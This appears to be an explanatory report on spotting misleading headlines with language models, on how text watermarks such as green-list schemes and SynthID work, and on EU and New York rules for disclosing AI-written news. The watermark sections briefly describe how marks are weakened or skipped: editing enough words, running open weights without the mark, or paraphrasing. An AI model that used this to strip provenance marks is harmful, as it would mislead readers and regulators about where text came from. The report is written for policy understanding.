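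Detecting and explaining what was misleading was harder than rewriting the headline. Given a good explanation, the small Qwen model successfully rewrote 88% of the headlines when it was free to change the style. When it had to detect and explain the problem itself, it succeeded with 27%. OMGuard's rates were 95% and 75%. A model told only that a headline was misleading, and not why, succeeded in 17% of cases.

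These rates cover only headlines that GPT-5 had already corrected. It had tried to correct all 500 misleading previews in the test set, succeeding with 78% when it could rewrite freely and 54% when it had to make minimal edits. The researchers used only the 265 that it fixed both ways. A language model also decided whether each repair had worked, although human evaluators agreed with 95% of a sample of GPT-5's corrections. OMGuard rewrote headlines heavily even when told to make minimal edits. Its versions scored 13 out of 100 for word overlap (BLEU) with the original headlines, compared with 46 for GPT-5's. An editor might reject such a heavy rewrite even if it is accurate.

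In 323 of the 500 misleading previews, the main problem was missing background or conditions, which a few words can often supply. Rewriting the headline fixed 88% of the previews whose problem was mainly in the text, but only 46% of those whose image created the wrong impression. For 20 previews that no new headline had fixed, the researchers generated a more suitable image, which worked 90% of the time. They don't recommend using generated images with real news, but an editor could choose a different photograph from the archive.

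### Language models as headline judges

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it the headline and the article and ask whether the headline is misleading. Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)*, using 60 articles about health, science and business. Three annotators had judged each headline, and the results depended heavily on how much the annotators agreed.

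| Annotators who found the headline misleading | Headlines | Flagged by ChatGPT-3.5 | Flagged by ChatGPT-4 | Flagged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 18 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Two | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| One | 10 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 23 | 21 | 1 | 6 |

ChatGPT-3.5 caught nearly all the misleading headlines, but it flagged nearly all the others too, including 21 of the 23 that no annotator objected to. ChatGPT-4 did well on the clear cases but missed most of the disputed ones. Rony and colleagues report ChatGPT-4's accuracy as 88%. But they also counted a headline as misleading if even one annotator did, and by that rule their table shows that ChatGPT-4 got 42 of 60 headlines right, or 70%. These models are now old, and the main lesson is that a model's measured accuracy depends on which human opinion counts as correct.

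A headline can also influence the model judging it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, studied this in Chinese news in November 2026. They first graded the wording of 63,926 headlines that three outlets published that year. Headlines built on suspense, threat or several manipulative devices at once made up 6.8% of those from Xinhua, the state news agency, and 17.2% of those from Jingchu Net. The share was highest in health news (25.2%). These figures measure how dramatic the headlines were, not how many misrepresented their articles.

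Zhou and Zhang took 30 real events and 30 invented ones and wrote five headlines for each: one neutral, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with a positive angle and one in the passive voice. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat) rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was on five-point scales.

A negative verb raised the misleadingness rating by 0.33 to 1.06 points compared with the neutral version. A loaded headline may deserve a worse rating, so this may not be a fault. Emotional headlines also raised severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52, which is more worrying because the event was the same. A platform that used such ratings to decide which stories to promote would reward or punish stories for their wording.

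When the models also received the article, the severity bias fell by 54% to 80%, though some remained in all four models. Including the article takes little effort, and this reduction is a good reason never to have a model judge a headline alone. If the percentages apply to the shifts for emotional headlines, MiMo would still have rated those events about 0.35 points more severe.

The study also had 20 people rate headlines about the 30 real events. They rated the negative versions 0.76 points more misleading than the neutral ones. This suggests that people and models react in the same direction, but 20 people are too few to establish that they react equally strongly. The reported comparison covers only misleadingness, so it doesn't show whether emotional headlines distort people's judgments of severity as much as the models'. Because the emotional headlines also contained an approximate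 number, the experiment can't separate the effect of the emotional wording from that of the number.

### Disagreement about what misleads

Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because people often disagree on the right answer. Agreement among Hanselowski and colleagues' five raters, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for all headline-article pairs but only 0.22 without the unrelated pairs. The raters could easily tell whether an article was on the same topic as a headline, but often disagreed about whether it supported the headline.

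Rony and colleagues give "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer" as an example of a misleading headline, because the article explains that any very hot drink may carry the risk. A reader who switched from tea to equally hot coffee would gain nothing. But the study in the article did measure tea drinking, so an editor could reasonably defend the headline. What a headline leaves out also matters less to readers who already know it. In the Turkish example, one human evaluator didn't find the preview misleading because they immediately associated the soldiers with the coup.

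Political views can also affect whether people find a headline misleading. Yoon and colleagues took articles that their model had flagged, from one conservative and one liberal outlet, and showed them to 100 online workers. Most workers agreed that the headlines were misleading, but liberal participants were more lenient towards the liberal outlet, while the others judged both outlets about equally. A platform that relies on human reviewers to settle disputes would need to consider their political views when choosing them.

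When researchers remove disputed cases, as Wei and Wan did, a checker's published accuracy applies only to headlines that people or models found easy to judge.

### What false alarms cost

Two checkers with the same accuracy can create very different amounts of work. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 headlines, of which 20 are misleading, and the error rates from *What's Left Unsaid?* apply. The largest Qwen model would catch about 15 of the 20 and wrongly flag 39 others. OMGuard would catch about 18 and wrongly flag 157. At two minutes of review per flag, OMGuard would catch two or three more misleading headlines but add about four hours of work for editors. Frequent false alarms may also lead editors to stop reading the warnings.

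A much larger share of flags would be correct where misleading headlines are common. Haneef and colleagues found spin in 45% of health headlines about studies of treatments. At that rate, the large Qwen model would flag about 364 headlines in 1,000, and 22 of those flags would be wrong. A newsroom could therefore benefit more from checking its health stories than from checking everything.

A checker's mistakes do more harm on a platform than in a newsroom, because the platform's warnings are public. If a platform checked a million headlines a day and 2% were misleading, even a false-positive rate of 4% would put about 39,000 unjustified warnings a day on other people's journalism. The platform could show warnings only for the highest scores, as in Yoon and colleagues' top 250, but it would then miss many misleading headlines. A newsroom can use a less certain checker, since a wrong suggestion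 made privately before publication does little harm.

Warnings can also attract readers to the headlines they are meant to discourage. *BaitWatcher* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a browser extension that shows a headline's incongruence score when the user points at it. Fourteen young adults used it for 30 minutes, and ten said that the scores affected which articles they chose. Some avoided headlines with high scores, but three clicked on them to find out why the scores were high. Participants suggested that the tool should explain its scores. A sentence such as "according to the article, this result may be due to chance" would satisfy readers' curiosity without a click and let them judge whether the warning was fair.

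## Can watermarks and disclosure rules identify machine-written news?

Watermarks can identify long machine-written articles if the model's developer applied the watermark and nobody has rewritten the text much. They work badly on headlines, and they don't work at all if the person running the model leaves the watermark out. Disclosure rules depend on publishers admitting that they used AI, and the EU's rule exempts news that a person has properly checked.

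### A green-list watermark, step by step

Ordinary detectors look for habits that a model picked up by accident, whereas a developer adds a watermark on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme that repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model scores every possible next token, as usual.
2. A fixed formula turns the previous token into a number.
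3. That number determines how the program splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but the same previous token always gives the same split.
4. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

A δ of 2 multiplies each green token's weight by e², or about 7.4. Suppose a headline begins with "Headache days" and only three words can follow, two of which, "dip" and "plunge", are green. The starting probabilities in this example are invented.

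| Next word | List | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fall" | red | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| "dip" | green | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| "plunge" | green | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The lists don't depend on what the words mean. Here the watermark doubles the chance of an exaggerated headline, but with a different previous word it might have reduced that chance.

A simpler version of the scheme bans red tokens altogether. This causes trouble after a word like "Barack", because "Obama" may be on the red list. Adding a constant avoids the problem, since a word that is almost certain stays almost certain whichever list it is on.

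To check a text, a program recalculates the lists and counts the green tokens, for which it needs the formula but not the language model. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, a writer who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about that often. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts. With γ at 0.5, the test gives these results:

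| Text | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| Headline of 12 tokens | 8 | 1.2 |
| Headline of 12 tokens | 12 | 3.5 |
| Headline of 16 tokens | 16 | 4.0 |
| Passage of 200 tokens | 140 | 5.7 |

A 12-token headline therefore can't reach the threshold even if every token is green. A platform could lower the threshold and flag only headlines that are entirely green. This test would wrongly flag about one human headline in 4,096 by chance. But if the model picks green tokens 70% of the time, the test would catch only 1.4% of the model's headlines.

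Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model write about 500 passages of 200 tokens from news-like prompts, and the test caught 98.4% of them. On average, about 160 of the 200 tokens were green. Most of the passages it missed gave the model little choice of words, often because the model was repeating memorised text. News may be harder to watermark than these passages, because a model that rewrites a real article has to keep the names, figures and quotations.

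The false-positive rate is calculated rather than estimated from sample texts, so it should hold for new models and for languages such as Kazakh, where ordinary detectors have failed badly. But repetition can make it inaccurate. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the full name 20 times gains 20 green tokens. Counting each pair of words only once fixes this.

### How SynthID-Text differs

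*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method. It changes the source of randomness a model uses to choose between words, rather than favouring a green list. Normally a random number settles whether the next word is "fall" or "dip". SynthID-Text draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities and holds a knockout tournament between them. A secret key and the last few words decide each match. Someone with the key can check whether the words in a text are the kind that would have won.

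The method has two modes, according to Nature Asia. One gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark, and the other preserves quality by keeping each word about as likely, averaged over many contexts, as it would be without the watermark. Google DeepMind tested the second mode on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges that the watermark is weak on short and factual passages. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so there is no choice of word for the watermark to influence.

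The rules make similar allowances for short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites a co-chair of the group that drafted the EU's code of practice on AI content. She said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the threshold had been set at 200 tokens. That is about 150 words, more than ten times the length of a typical headline.

### What a watermark depends on

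A watermark is useful only if the developer applies it, enough of it survives editing, and the person checking the text has access to a detector.

Openly released models are the biggest gap in watermarking. The software that picks the words adds the watermark, which isn't built into the model's weights. The AI researcher Raschka points out that adding it requires no retraining. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls that software, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them with other software and leave the watermark out. A propagandist could write everything with such a model, or use it to paraphrase watermarked text from a commercial chatbot.

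Light editing often fails to remove a strong watermark. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, all 1,000 tokens of a text are green, and an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn two tokens red, because it also alters the list for the next token. Even if every change does this, 600 green tokens remain and z is 6.3.

A weaker watermark in a shorter text is more fragile. In the 200-token passage with 140 green tokens, replacing a word at random gives that word and the next one each a 50% chance of being green, down from 70%. About 30 scattered replacements would, on average, bring z below 4. An editor might make that many changes without trying to remove the watermark.

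A watermark can also appear in text that a person mostly wrote. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word, so a reporter who used Claude to translate their own Spanish article would appear to have used AI to write it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases could also pick up the watermark, even if Claude only tidied them up. This is less likely if Claude corrected only the grammar, because a handful of corrections may leave too little of the watermark to detect.

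Access to detectors is a problem because each company has its own watermark key. Anthropic's detector can identify text from Claude but not from ChatGPT or Gemini, so a platform would have to run every company's detector, and the false positives would add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 3 in 100,000 human texts, a million human articles would produce about 300 false flags. Publishing the keys would let anyone check a text, but it would also help people remove watermarks or forge them in human-written text.

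In August 2026, Anthropic promised to offer a detector soon. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require companies to provide a means of detection as well as a watermark or other mark. The Commission wants a shared public standard eventually, but companies may use their own detectors until one exists.

### Signed records of origin

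A signed record of origin is attached to a file and identifies who made or processed that file. The signer's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one letter of the file, its fingerprint changes and the check fails.

The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software already use. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to images that Claude produces. The EU's code of practice combines signed records with watermarks for companies that sign the code, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

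A publisher's signature can show where an article came from, but not whether it is true. If a newspaper signs an article with the false headline "New drug halves headache days", the signature is still valid. Signatures would be more useful against imitation. The fake *Tagesschau* posts that CORRECTIV obtained from ChatGPT could not have carried the broadcaster's signature. However, the articles that the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" network placed in real outlets could have carried those outlets' signatures.

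Text also loses its signed record easily, because copying the words from a web page leaves the record behind. Readers can't infer much from a missing signature until most publishers sign their work.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can read, which is why Anthropic and others are adding watermarks. Organisations that use these systems must also disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. These include politics, health, justice and science, so the rule covers most serious news.

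There is a large exception. A publisher doesn't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it, or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's guidelines interpret this strictly:

- The reviewer has to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the spelling or approving the text after a quick glance is not enough.
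- If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved an article, the exception no longer applies. A tool that rewrites headlines just before publication could therefore create a duty to label them.
- Readers must be able to find out easily who is responsible for the publication and how to contact them.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

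All these duties are in force as of December 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Text generated before August needs no label. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

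The Commission published the final code of practice in June. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. Others must show this another way and may face more questions from regulators. According to Anthropic, the code has around 190 signatories.

Because the rule exempts machine-written text that an editor has checked, an article without a label may still be machine-written. Knowing that an editor checked an article is arguably more useful to a reader than knowing who drafted it, since checking matters more to accuracy. But the rule relies on publishers to be honest about their checks, and a propaganda network like CopyCop has no reason to label anything.

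### New York's bill

No US state had a law on how newsrooms use AI as of October 2026, according to R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026). New York came closest when its legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and no decision had been reported by early December.

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous label at the top of any news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The bill covers sports, weather and entertainment as well as politics. The penalty would be $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and a court could also order the outlet to stop violating the law.

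The bill exempts anything eligible for copyright registration. Under federal guidance, a work that contains AI-generated material can qualify if a person contributed enough of the authorship, which officials decide case by case. New York would therefore ask how much a person created, while the EU asks whether a person checked the result. The two tests can give opposite answers:

| Article on a matter of public interest | EU rule | New York bill |
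|---|---|---|
| AI writes it, and an editor checks the facts but changes nothing | no label | probably a label |
| AI drafts it, and a writer reworks it extensively, but nobody checks the facts | probably a label | probably no label |
| A person writes it and invents the facts | no label | no label |

Hochul vetoed a different AI bill in November, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. The bill would have made AI platforms warn users that the platforms' answers may be inaccurate. Hochul objected that it covered all generative AI in every context, including artistic work, and might violate free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but its opponents also raise free-speech objections.

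### Should newsrooms label AI use?

The main argument for a legal requirement is that voluntary disclosure hasn't worked. Few American newspapers disclose their AI use, and some have broken their own policies. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild journalists' union, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them (*New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026). A law would also protect careful outlets from competitors that publish unchecked machine text as ordinary reporting.

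Press-freedom groups object to the government telling news organisations what to print. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that a compulsory label forces outlets to take a position on a public controversy. He also fears that officials could use court orders to censor outlets. The risk of censorship is more serious than the fines, because a state government that dislikes a newspaper could use a labelling dispute to interfere with its coverage.

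The word "substantially" is hard to apply in practice. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, asks whether it would cover research or a grammar check. The R Street Institute, which generally favours limited regulation, predicts that cautious outlets would label everything or stop using AI, and that small newsrooms would suffer most. If outlets labelled everything, readers could no longer use the label to tell a checked article from an unchecked one. Labels also hurt honest outlets, because they make people doubt true headlines as well as false ones.

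*The Wall Street Journal* decided in August 2026 not to require its opinion writers to disclose AI use. Dupré (2026) describes the case in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller had published an opinion piece in the paper criticising the US Treasury secretary. Readers suspected that AI had written it and posted results from the AI detector Pangram. Druckenmiller confirmed using AI, compared it to using a calculator for maths, and said, "My name is on the piece." The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, called AI a "fact of modern life" and defended publishing the piece without a disclosure, arguing that it expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

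Gigot's argument is reasonable for opinion pieces, where readers mainly want to know whose view they are reading. Politicians and executives have long put their names to articles their staff drafted. The argument is much weaker for news reports, where a sincere reporter can still publish a quotation that a chatbot invented. Even in an opinion piece, a model may make a claim sound more certain than the author intended without the author noticing.

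The EU's exception would probably cover a piece like Druckenmiller's if an editor had checked its facts. Under New York's bill, whether the piece needed a disclosure would depend on how much of the wording was Druckenmiller's own. Neither a watermark nor Pangram could show that.
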